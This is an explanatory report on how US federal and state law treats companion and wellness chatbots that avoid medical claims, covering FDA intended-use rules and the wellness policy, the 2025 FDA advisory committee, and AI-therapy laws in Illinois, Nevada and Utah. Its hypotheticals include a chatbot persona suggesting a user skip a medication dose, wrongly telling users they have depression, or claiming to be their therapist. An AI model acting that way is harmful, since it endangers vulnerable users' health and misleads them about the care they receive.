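# Regulating AI companions and wellness chatbots that make no medical claims

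## What companion and wellness chatbots are, and why a medical claim matters

Companion and wellness chatbots are computer programs that talk with people about their lives and feelings. Companion chatbots offer friendship or romance, while wellness chatbots offer relief from stress, low mood or poor sleep. Most of these chatbots now run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and talking with one can resemble talking with a friend or therapist. Providers, the companies that offer them to the public, mostly avoid medical claims, which are statements that a product diagnoses, treats, cures, mitigates or prevents a disease or condition. The law generally treats a product that carries such a claim as a medical device, and its provider must meet safety and evidence requirements, often before the first sale. A chatbot without a medical claim usually falls under consumer protection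 law, privacy law and, since 2025, a growing number of statutes specific to chatbots.

### Three kinds of product

A companion chatbot is an AI system built or used to sustain a personal relationship with a user over many conversations. On Character.AI, for example, users create or talk with "characters", which may be fictional people, celebrities or anime figures. Michael Robb, who has co-written surveys for the US children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media, calls it the most popular companion platform among teenagers. Scholars sometimes define the category more broadly. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) includes any AI system that provides companionship to a human, whatever its designer intended, so ChatGPT is a companion for anyone who treats it as a friend. State legislators have each written their own definition.

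Wellness chatbots are AI systems for stress, mood, sleep or self-help whose providers do not claim that they diagnose or treat disease. One example is Ash, which Slingshot AI presents as a consumer wellbeing app for daily struggles such as stress and relationships. On its website, the company says Ash is not designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders, and tells people in a crisis to contact 988, the US suicide and crisis line.

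ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, a chatbot that OpenAI sells for many tasks and that some people also use for emotional support. More than a million people a week talk to it about suicide, according to *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI has the software check for signs of suicidal thinking, point users to crisis lines and suggest breaks in long conversations.

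### How many people use them

Estimates of use vary widely, mostly because pollsters ask different questions. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, compared with 42% who used them to search for information, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Use for emotional support or advice and for companionship was far more common among young adults, at 20% and 7% of those under 30, compared with 2% and 1% of those aged 65 or over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

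Two 2025 surveys of teenagers aged 13 to 17 give very different figures for companion-like use of chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, which surveyed 1,458 US teenagers in autumn, 64% said they used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. In Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, conducted a few months earlier, 72% of 1,060 teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% did so a few times a month or more. The results are compatible because Common Sense Media told respondents that ChatGPT or Claude could count if they used it as a companion, and its examples of companion use included chatting about one's day. The 72% therefore includes teenagers who used general chatbots in this way, and is a poor guide to how many have an account with Character.AI.

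Younger children use chatbots too, although the most popular ones officially require users to be at least 13. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of American 9-year-olds and nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 37% of those who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of that group said AI sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do.

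Use of chatbots for mental health appears to be rising. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, and that 63% of those who did had told nobody. The 19.2% figure comes from a November 2025 survey of 1,009 young people (The Washington Times, 2026). The JED Foundation, a US mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 and found that nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or comfort. Students who turned to AI in distress also reported worse mental health, but JED's Kayla Anderson cautioned in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data cannot show whether the chatbots contributed to the distress or the distress came first.

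Young people outside the United States also use AI as a companion. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that a third had used AI this way (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

The Jed Foundation and the research company Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24 about generative AI and mental health. Twelve percent had used generative AI for mental health, and 69% of those had used tools not designed for that purpose. Rules that cover only products sold for companionship or wellness would miss much of this use.

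### How the same conversation can fall under different law

Suppose a user writes late one evening that she has slept badly for weeks and no longer enjoys anything. The chatbot asks about her day, helps her question a harsh thought about herself and suggests a walk in the morning. A therapist might do much the same. Which rules apply in the United States depends heavily on how the provider has offered the software:

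1. The provider advertises a treatment for depression. That is a medical claim, so the software is a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence that it is safe and works.
2. The provider advertises help with stress and better sleep habits, and mentions no disease. The FDA's general wellness policy may then apply, under which the agency does not regulate low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. The advertising must still be truthful.
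3. The provider advertises a friend who remembers every talk. In some states a companion chatbot law may then require an AI disclosure, a notice that the user is talking to a machine, and a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help.
4. The provider advertises an assistant for writing, coding and everyday questions. Whether a companion law reaches the conversation then depends on the wording of each statute and sometimes on what the software can do.

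These cases can overlap. A provider that sells a friend who helps with stress may face the second and third together.

The key concept is intended use, the purpose for which a product is offered, as shown by its maker's claims and conduct. eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, bases its definition on "the objective intent of the persons legally responsible for the labeling". "Objective" means that officials infer the purpose from outward evidence and need not establish the founders' private intentions. The evidence can include what the company says, how it designed the product and the circumstances in which it distributes it.

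Many providers state their product's intended use in writing. Wysa's *Terms and policies* describe its AI Coach as a source of techniques for managing emotions "in a self-help and self-monitoring context", and rule out diagnosis, treatment or cure. Such a statement is evidence of intended use but isn't decisive. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload medical records, in January 2026, it also said the product was not for diagnosis or treatment. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile respond in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA may also consider a product's design and what the company knows about its actual use. They also treat missing safeguards against self-diagnosis as a design choice that reveals the intended use. This inference is disputable, because a company can foresee a use without offering its product for it.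 The essay is also urging the FDA to act on chatbots it had so far left alone.

A company can quickly change how it describes a chatbot without changing how the chatbot talks to users. Earkick, a mental health app whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, at first avoided the word "therapist". Users began using the word in reviews, and the company adopted it so that the app would turn up in searches. In September 2025 the company backed away from such language, replacing "empathetic AI counselor" on its website with "chatbot for self care" (Shastri, 2025, *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*).

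The availability of Ash, an app from Slingshot AI, depends on local regulation. The company says that Ash treats no disorder, but it has publicised a study of 300 users, conducted with New York University researchers, in which symptoms of anxiety and depression improved, according to ClearHealthCosts (2026). A regulator could take this publicity as evidence of a medical purpose. Slingshot AI offers Ash as a wellness product in the United States, but it blocked access in Illinois, which has banned AI therapy, and urged users there to complain to their legislators. In January 2026 it told British users that it was withdrawing the app over concerns about regulation. Aguilar (2026) noted that the United Kingdom leaves providers little room to argue that their product is for wellness and therefore not a medical device.

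Providers have a practical reason to avoid making medical claims. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot that delivered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy through fixed rules, once operated in more than 120 countries. It closed in 2025 while seeking FDA approval. Cooper and colleagues attribute the closure partly to the FDA not having worked out how to regulate such a product, and partly to competition from newer chatbots whose makers never sought approval. Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, similarly said in STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025) that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it. By early February 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI psychotherapy chatbot, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills (2026).

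Experts interviewed by Cooper and colleagues compared the choice of whether to make a medical claim to the choice between selling a medicine and selling a food supplement. The seller of an over-the-counter drug promises specific relief for a specific complaint and must be able to prove it, while a supplement seller promises little and has less to prove. Some of the experts thought a supplement-like chatbot was acceptable if its risks were equally small, and others did not. The comparison is weaker when a person with depression uses the chatbot every night, because promising less does not reduce that user's risk.

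### What each authority can do

Six kinds of authority may take an interest in a chatbot, and their powers differ.

| Authority | Example | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device regulator | The FDA | Treats a product as a device, demands evidence, issues warnings and seeks court orders to stop sales. It may also use enforcement discretion, a choice not to enforce a requirement. |
| Consumer protection agency | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demands information from companies, acts against deceptive or unfair practices and seeks orders that change how a company behaves. |
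| State legislature | The California Legislature | Writes new duties or bans, sets penalties and may create a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue without waiting for the government. |
| Attorney general | The Attorney General of Texas | Investigates companies and sues them under the state's consumer protection laws. |
| Data protection authority | Italy's Garante | Investigates the use of personal data, orders a provider to stop using it and imposes fines. |
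| Court | A state or federal court | Awards damages, orders a provider to change its conduct, interprets statutes and can block a state law that conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law. |

Several authorities can act on the same facts. If an advertisement promises relief from depression, the FDA may use it as evidence of the product's intended use, and the FTC may use it as evidence of deception. An authority can also act without accusing anyone. In September 2025, the FTC opened inquiries into how seven chatbot companies, including Character.AI and the parent companies of ChatGPT and Instagram, test for harm to children and teenagers.

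### The example app

To make the rules easier to compare, this report uses an invented example app, a paid service that offers adults nightly chats for stress and loneliness. Users talk to a persona named Robin, which remembers past conversations and may ask on Tuesday how Monday's difficult meeting went. The provider makes no claim about any disease.

Some of its users are nevertheless under 18, and some have depression. Both are plausible, since many children below the official minimum age use chatbots and many young people turn to them in distress. The app also has features of both a companion chatbot (Robin's name and memory) and a wellness chatbot (the promise of relief from stress).

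### Turning points, 2023 to December 2026

- February 2023: Italy's data protection authority orders the companion chatbot Replika to stop processing Italian users' data.
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- October 2024: Megan Garcia sues Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer.
- March 2025: A Dartmouth team publishes the first known randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, Therabot.
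- May 2025: New York enacts a law on AI companions.
- June 2025: Woebot closes its app.
- August 2025: Illinois bans AI therapy.
- August 2025: The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sue OpenAI after his suicide.
- September 2025: The FTC opens its inquiries into seven chatbot companies.
- October 2025: California enacts its companion chatbot law.
- November 2025: New York's law takes effect.
- November 2025: FDA advisers discuss generative AI devices for mental health.
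- November 2025: Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors.
- December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
- December 2025: China's internet regulator publishes draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities.
- January 2026: California's law takes effect.
- January 2026: The FDA updates its general wellness guidance.
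- January 2026: Slingshot AI withdraws Ash from the United Kingdom.
- March 2026: Australian online safety codes that cover AI companions take effect.
- August 2026: The date arrives that the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set for its AI disclosure duty.
- October 2026: Common Sense Media and the JED Foundation publish new national surveys of children's chatbot use.

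## When a chatbot becomes a medical device in the United States

In the United States, a chatbot is a medical device if its intended use meets the definition in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and falls outside an exclusion that Congress added in 2016. Even then, the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules against it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for its outside advisers, the FDA wrote that most mental health apps on the market are consumer wellness products that it has neither reviewed nor authorised.

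### The definition and the 2016 exclusion

Under the Act, a device is an instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body. The FDA applies this definition to software, including software for psychiatric conditions. To define mental illness, the FDA briefing used the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which requires a clinically significant disturbance in thinking, emotion or behaviour. Major depression and panic disorder meet this requirement, but a stressful week or loneliness alone does not.

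In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software from the definition of a medical device. The exclusion covers software functions that are for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease or condition. An app that encourages morning walks meets both requirements. If the provider offers the walks as a treatment for depression, the software is related to a disease and the exclusion no longer applies. The exclusion applies to individual functions rather than whole products, so an app's relaxation chat can fall outside device law while its depression questionnaire falls inside it.

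Wellness software has firmer protection than physical wellness products with the same purpose, because only Congress can repeal the statutory exclusion for software. The physical products depend on enforcement discretion, as the law firm Covington explains in *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), and the FDA can end that discretion by revising a guidance document.

### The general wellness policy

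*General Wellness* (2026), an FDA guidance document dated 6 January 2026, explains how the agency reads the exclusion, but it does not bind the agency or companies. The FDA does not intend to examine whether a low-risk general wellness product is a device or, if it is one, to enforce the requirements on registration, premarket review, labelling, manufacturing quality or the reporting of injuries. This policy covers products that providers offer only for general wellness and that pose a low risk to users and other people.

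The FDA accepts two categories of wellness claim, and most chatbot providers rely on the one that mentions no disease. These claims may concern relaxation, stress, sleep, self-esteem, mental acuity, weight, fitness or sexual function. A provider may advertise help with managing stress, but a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder is outside this category.

The other category covers claims that link a healthy habit to a chronic disease. The provider has to say that the habit "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. The link also has to be generally accepted, as shown by peer-reviewed publications or official statements from professional bodies. The FDA's examples include software that records sleep, work and exercise to help people who may benefit in living well with anxiety, and software that coaches breathing and relaxation for people with migraine.

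Software marketed with claims of this kind may not qualify for the 2016 exclusion, which requires software to be unrelated to disease. The FDA states that software playing music for relaxation is not a device. It does not say the same of software that reminds users to avoid strong sun to reduce their risk of skin cancer, although the policy covers that software. A provider that names a disease in its advertising is therefore probably relying on the FDA's choice not to enforce device requirements, rather than on the statute.

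To judge risk, the FDA asks whether a product is invasive or implanted, and whether its technology could endanger people without specific regulatory controls. It also recommends checking whether the agency already regulates products of the same type. Its examples of products that are not low-risk include tanning lamps, implants, lasers and electrical brain stimulation. All of these can injure the body directly, and none of the guidance's examples is a chatbot.

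This leaves room for argument about a chatbot that talks at length with a distressed user. A critic could argue that a chatbot teaching behavioural therapy techniques is the same type of product as the computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders that the FDA already regulates. A provider could answer that the 2016 exclusion, as worded, has no risk test, so software for stress is not a device however risky it is. But the FDA applies both of its conditions, including low risk, when it explains why the music software is not a device.

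The 2026 revision changed little for chatbots. It kept the formal definition of a general wellness product from the previous version, dated September 2019, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026). The main change is that the FDA may now accept wearables that estimate values such as blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin as wellness products, under certain conditions. *The FDA Opens a Wider Door for Wellness Wearables* (Nguyen and Trigg, 2026) describes this as an apparent departure from a warning letter the agency had sent six months earlier to Whoop, whose product offered insights into blood pressure.

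The revision would affect the example app if Robin began to interpret smartwatch readings. The app could then suggest that a user see a health professional about an unusual reading, but it could not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment.

The FDA warns that falling within the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

### Devices that the FDA leaves alone, and those it regulates

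Some software meets the definition of a device because it is for people with a diagnosis, but the FDA does not enforce the device requirements for it, since the risk is low. The FDA briefing gives two mental health examples. One app offers patients with psychiatric conditions a "skill of the day", a behavioural technique they can use when their anxiety rises. Another gives people recovering from addiction educational information, reminders or motivational guidance.

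Both examples describe modest functions, and a provider should be cautious about extending them to a chatbot that generates unscripted replies. The FDA also describes its restraint as its position "at this time", so a provider that relies on it has less security than one whose software Congress has excluded.

Beyond these cases, a provider generally needs authorisation before it can sell the product, although the lowest-risk devices are mostly exempt from premarket review. There are three main routes:

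- **510(k) notification:** the provider shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.
- **De Novo classification:** the FDA classifies a new type of device with low to moderate risk that has no such equivalent.
- **Premarket approval:** the provider of a high-risk device demonstrates its safety and effectiveness independently.

Evidence for a mental health device typically comes from a randomised trial. Many participants improve on a placebo, so the FDA looks for a control group that uses a convincing imitation of the product without its active therapeutic element. By November 2025 the agency had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices. Most were available only on prescription, and none used AI. Woebot closed before completing this process.

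### Eight advertising sentences for the example app

The sentences below are invented, and the FDA has not ruled on any of them. The likely status of each is inferred from the definition, the exclusion and the FDA's published examples.

| Advertising sentence | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Robin helps you unwind after a hard day." | Not a device | Relaxation is an accepted wellness purpose, and the sentence mentions no disease. |
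| "Manage stress and build better sleep habits." | Not a device | Stress and sleep management are both on the FDA's list of wellness purposes. |
| "Someone to talk to when you feel lonely." | Probably not a device | Loneliness is not a disease, although companionship is missing from the FDA's list. |
| "Robin coaches relaxation skills which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help you live well with anxiety." | Probably within the general wellness policy | The wording follows the FDA's formula, but the provider needs generally accepted evidence for the connection. |
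| "Diagnosed with an anxiety disorder? Get a new coping skill every day." | Device, possibly under enforcement discretion | The offer resembles the "skill of the day" example. Open-ended conversation about the disorder would go further. |
| "Clinically proven to reduce anxiety." | Unclear, and risky for the provider | "Anxiety" can mean a passing feeling or a disorder, and "clinically proven" points towards the disorder. |
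| "Answer ten questions and find out if you have depression." | Device, probably needing authorisation | The app offers to diagnose a disease. |
| "Robin treats depression." | Device needing authorisation | The app offers to treat a disease. |

The general wellness policy does not apply if any of a product's intended uses goes beyond wellness. The policy would therefore not cover a chatbot if a single sentence on its website promised to treat depression, even if many other pages discussed only stress.

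### Evidence beyond the advertising, and the value of a disclaimer

Suppose the provider of the example app renames the persona "Dr Robin", has it give users a standard depression questionnaire at the start of each week, and distributes the app through psychiatric clinics. An official could reasonably conclude from this design and distribution that the app is meant to treat depression, even if every advertisement mentions only stress.

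The chatbot's replies may matter too. The law firm Hall Render, in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), advises companies to consider realistic outputs and user interactions as well as their product claims. This advice is hard to follow with a language model because the provider does not write each reply. If Robin occasionally tells users they have major depression, the provider can call it an error. That explanation is less convincing if the provider knows Robin does this often and leaves the software unchanged.

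A disclaimer helps when it matches the rest of the product. In one FDA example, a fitness wearable qualifies as a wellness product partly because its maker labels it for exercise only and disclaims any diagnostic use. The agency also expects instructions, promotional material and other marketing to stay within the stated intended use. A line such as "not a substitute for therapy" will therefore do little to keep an app from being regulated as a medical device if its other pages promise relief from depression.

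The FDA has expressed similar doubt about disclaimers within conversations. According to Hall Render, the agency noted in August 2026 that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an output less directive if the output otherwise tells the user what to do. The remark concerns the risk of software that is already a device, but it shows that the agency may give little weight to a standard phrase.

As currently advertised, the example app is probably not a medical device. Managing stress is an accepted wellness purpose, and advertising about loneliness and friendship does not refer to a disease. The app's intended use does not change just because some users have depression, and the general wellness policy sets no minimum age. Regardless of the app's FDA status, the provider may have to comply with state laws that restrict AI therapy.

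### The November 2025 advisory committee

On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met online to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not cover widely available generative AI tools. The committee instead considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot, described in the agency's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). The chatbot would use a large language model to imitate conversation with a human therapist. It would treat major depressive disorder in adults aged 22 or over who were not in therapy, and they would use it alone at home.

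Committee members thought such a product could bring earlier treatment to more people, especially in rural areas, but they also saw serious risks. The approved minutes, FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), list missed signs of self-harm, unsafe or invented advice, bias, loss of privacy, overuse and dependence. Another concern was drift, a change in the software's behaviour over time, which could leave patients using a product that differs from the one in the trial.

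The committee proposed controls for each stage of use. Before prescribing the chatbot, a clinician would examine the patient, partly to rule out physical causes of the symptoms, and agree on a plan with the patient in case the symptoms worsened. The app could include a button that connects the user to emergency help with one tap. Its label would state that the user is talking to AI, warn against overuse and explain how the company handles data. After launch, the company would monitor for drift, excessive use and harmful events.

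Members also wanted stronger trials. They doubted the value of comparing a chatbot with a waiting list, a common design in which the control group receives nothing. They asked for measures of patients' daily functioning as well as symptom scores, and for a count of the safety events that the software misses.

One speaker, Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, had led the trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot. His team's early models, trained on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective replies, so experts wrote new training material by hand. The resulting chatbot strongly improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. During the trial, staff monitored all messages in near real time and intervened when necessary, so it is hard to predict how the chatbot would perform without this supervision.

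The FDA then asked what would happen if the manufacturer widened the imaginary product's use:

- **Sale without a prescription to people already diagnosed with depression.** The committee would consider this only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use and a reliable way to confirm the diagnosis.
- **Diagnosis and treatment without a clinician.** Members considered this much riskier. They said current AI cannot reliably rule out other illnesses, judge severity and detect suicidal thinking.
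- **Diagnosis and treatment of several conditions related to sadness.** The committee rated this as the riskiest version, because each added condition gives the software more ways to miss something.
- **Use by people aged 21 or younger.** Members wanted large trials in this age group and continuous oversight by clinicians, and were strongly uncomfortable with any use without a prescription.

The version for several conditions most resembles how people already use ordinary chatbots. Its hypothetical user feels sad, has no diagnosis and has not seen a clinician. This version differs from the example app mainly in its manufacturer's medical claim, and the committee's controls would apply only to the product with that claim.

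### What the FDA has done since

The January 2026 guidance did not include the precise definitions the committee had requested to separate therapy from wellness. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The agency stresses that the paper is not guidance, does not change policy and does not address whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

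The paper suggests judging risk on two scales. One runs from giving information, through directing a user's actions, to acting without human help. The other measures the harm that relying on a wrong output could cause. Hall Render reports that the agency also asks about long conversations that gradually turn into recommendations. A companion chatbot could easily have such a conversation. For example, Robin might begin by sympathising about a bad night and end by suggesting that the user skip a dose of medicine.

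The FDA's discussion paper gives little help to providers unsure whether their chatbots are medical devices. The FDA acknowledges that some or all generative AI functions in healthcare may lie outside its focus but does not explain which, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists.

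A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that, as of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, for mental health or any other purpose. The agency has authorised other software for psychiatric conditions. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from an app company, reports that the FDA cleared Motivista on 30 July 2026 for certain symptoms of schizophrenia, but that the product is not conversational AI.

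AI therapy has entered an FDA pilot programme called TEMPO. Reuter explains in *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot* (2026) that companies in the pilot are exempt from certain premarket requirements while they collect data on real patients through Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. One participant, Limbic, delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone using an AI voice agent. Providers that state a medical purpose can therefore use the pilot to reach patients before authorisation.

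The FDA also lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices as "under construction". Many companies would rather wait for such guidance than test the current rules. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools stay just outside the regulated area because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

### The objection to a test based on claims

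Critics argue that the current approach focuses on how chatbots are advertised when it should focus on how they affect users. Sneha Dave, who leads Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told the November 2025 committee that AI companions often serve as mental health support without evidence that they are safe or effective, and urged the FDA to regulate them as medical devices. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, called the distinction between wellness tools and mental health devices flawed because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. She also doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed a warning label.

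The current approach can also discourage research, because a provider that publicises results like those for Ash creates evidence that its product has a medical purpose. A provider can avoid this by never studying whether its product helps or harms people with depression.

Providers reply that ordinary support is useful and mostly low-risk. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI told the committee that people turn to generative AI because they cannot get other help, and that existing FDA rules already address the main risks of wellness products. When asked how Ash separates wellness from medicine, he pointed to repeated notices that it cannot diagnose and that users should combine it with professional care. His company has an obvious interest in this answer, and Zuckerman's doubt about warnings applies to it. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative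 AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that the word "device" should not extend to tools outside the statutory definition.

A test based only on use would be hard to reconcile with the statute, which is about intention, and hard to apply. A general-purpose assistant may help with a recipe in one message and a divorce in the next, so the FDA would have to review almost every popular chatbot as a medical product. The digital mental health devices it has authorised so far each address a specific condition, which gives a trial something to measure, but there is no equivalent for comforting a lonely person. Zuckerman herself said that evaluating constantly changing systems is nearly impossible with the FDA's limited resources, which counts against a large expansion of its work.

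The critics are more persuasive about chatbots that behave like therapists. An app that assesses a user's depression and then leads her through a course of cognitive behavioural therapy performs a recognisable treatment, whatever its advertising says. The FDA could use such a design as evidence of intended use under current law. This would let it regulate products whose providers have merely removed the word "therapy" from their websites, without regulating friendly conversation.

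## State limits on offering or advertising AI therapy

American states license psychologists, counsellors and social workers, and can punish people who practise without a licence. This power does not depend on device law, so a state can restrict AI therapy even where the FDA leaves the software alone. The Becker's Behavioral Health article *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) reports that seven states had restricted these chatbots by mid-2026, and traces most of the bans to the licensing power.

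States have used three methods. Illinois bans companies from delivering therapy through AI. Tennessee bans AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals. Utah permits mental health chatbots but regulates their data handling, advertising and disclosures. Nevada combines the first two methods.

### Illinois

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly covers therapy through internet-based AI. It is not a defence that users were told they were talking to a machine or that there is evidence the software works.

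The Act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". Because "improve" can apply to people without a disorder, a wellness chatbot provider that makes no disease claims, and so satisfies the FDA, could still be offering therapy in Illinois.

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and certain self-help material. Peer support must come from people who have lived through mental illness or addiction, which rules out a chatbot. Most wellness providers will therefore rely on the exemption for publicly available "self-help materials and educational resources" that do not claim to offer therapy. A book or a recorded meditation fits easily, but it is less clear that "materials" includes software that writes a new reply to each user.

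Hiring a psychologist to supervise the chatbot would not solve the problem, because licensed professionals may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records. They also need a client's written consent before using it in a session that they record or transcribe.

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates violations and, after a hearing, can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act contains no rules on advertising within chatbot conversations and no special defence for careful providers.

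### Nevada

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits an AI provider from stating or implying that its system can provide professional mental health care. The provider may not call the system, or any avatar within it, a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor, or use any other common term for such a professional. The law took effect on 1 July 2025, less than a month after the governor signed it, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025).

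The same law bans systems "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as professional mental health care if a human provided it. It defines such care as services related to the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of mental illness or of emotional or behavioural disorders. This is narrower than Illinois's definition, and ordinary help with a stressful week probably falls outside it. The words "specifically programmed" also help providers of general-purpose assistants, which may end up offering something like therapy without having been built to do so.

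Nevada allows advertising for self-help products that do not purport to offer professional care. The exemption covers "products" as well as literature, so it fits an app better than the Illinois wording does. But it applies only to advertising. If a company has programmed software to treat depression, the separate ban on offering such software still applies, even if the company calls it self-help.

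Nevada's Division of Public and Behavioral Health can investigate and sue for up to $15,000 per violation. Neither Nevada nor Illinois specifies whether each user, conversation or advertisement is a separate violation, so a provider cannot easily calculate how much it could owe. Nevada's law also stops public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of school counsellors, psychologists and social workers. Like the Illinois Act, it does not regulate the sale of chatbot users' data or give careful providers a special defence.

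### Utah

Utah has regulated mental health chatbots since May 2025 but does not ban them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) defines a mental health chatbot by two conditions. The product must use generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. It must also be something that the supplier represents, or a reasonable person would believe, can provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental health condition.

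Under the second condition, careful advertising alone does not keep a provider outside the law, because officials can also consider what a reasonable user would believe. The law exempts software that only plays scripted exercises or only matches people with human therapists. Woebot, which followed fixed rules, might have qualified for the first exemption, but a chatbot built on a large language model would not.

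Suppliers of mental health chatbots have duties in three areas:

- **Data.** They may not sell or share a user's identifiable health information or anything the user types. They may share health information with a contractor that the chatbot needs in order to work, if both follow federal health privacy rules. They may also pass it to a health care provider with the user's consent, or to the user's health plan on request.
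- **Advertising.** The chatbot must label any advertisement in a conversation and disclose the business relationship behind it. The supplier may not use what a user types to choose or tailor advertisements, although it may use it to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself. Recommending a licensed therapist remains lawful.
- **Disclosure.** The chatbot must state that it is AI before first use, after a gap of more than seven days, and whenever the user asks.

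Many apps send each message to another company's language model, but the data rule's exception for contractors mentions only health information, not other user input. Read literally, the rule would let a supplier forward a message about insomnia but not one about football. A court might well avoid that result, but a careful supplier should still have a suitable contract with its model company.

Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation or go to court, where a judge can also order the supplier to give up money it made unlawfully. Breaking a court or administrative order can cost up to $5,000 per violation.

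The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) gives chatbot suppliers a legal defence if they write a safety policy, file it with the state's Division of Professional Licensing, pay a fee and follow the policy. They must also keep records of the underlying models, the training data and their safety work. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development, how users can report harm, how the chatbot responds to immediate danger, and how the company puts users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit.

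The supplier's hardest requirement is to test, before launch and regularly afterwards, that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human therapist. The law does not specify how to measure either risk.

The defence applies only when someone accuses the supplier of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under Utah's licensing law, such as practising without a licence. It does not protect the supplier from fines for selling data or omitting a disclosure.

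### The example app in the three states

The table applies the three statutes to the example app's current offer and to some invented changes.

| Wording or behaviour | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nightly chats for stress and loneliness" | Some risk, because "improve" is broad. The self-help exemption may apply. | Low risk | Uncertain. It depends on whether a reasonable user would expect help with a mental health condition. |
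| "Therapy-quality support at 2 a.m." | High risk: the provider is advertising therapy. | High risk: the phrase implies professional care. | Lawful if true, but the app probably becomes a mental health chatbot. |
| Persona named "Robin, your AI counselor" | High risk, even with the word "AI" | Prohibited title | Strong evidence that the app is a mental health chatbot |
| Robin once tells a user, "I'm your therapist." | Evidence that the app offers therapy | Risk mainly if the provider knowingly caused the reply | Evidence of what users would reasonably believe |
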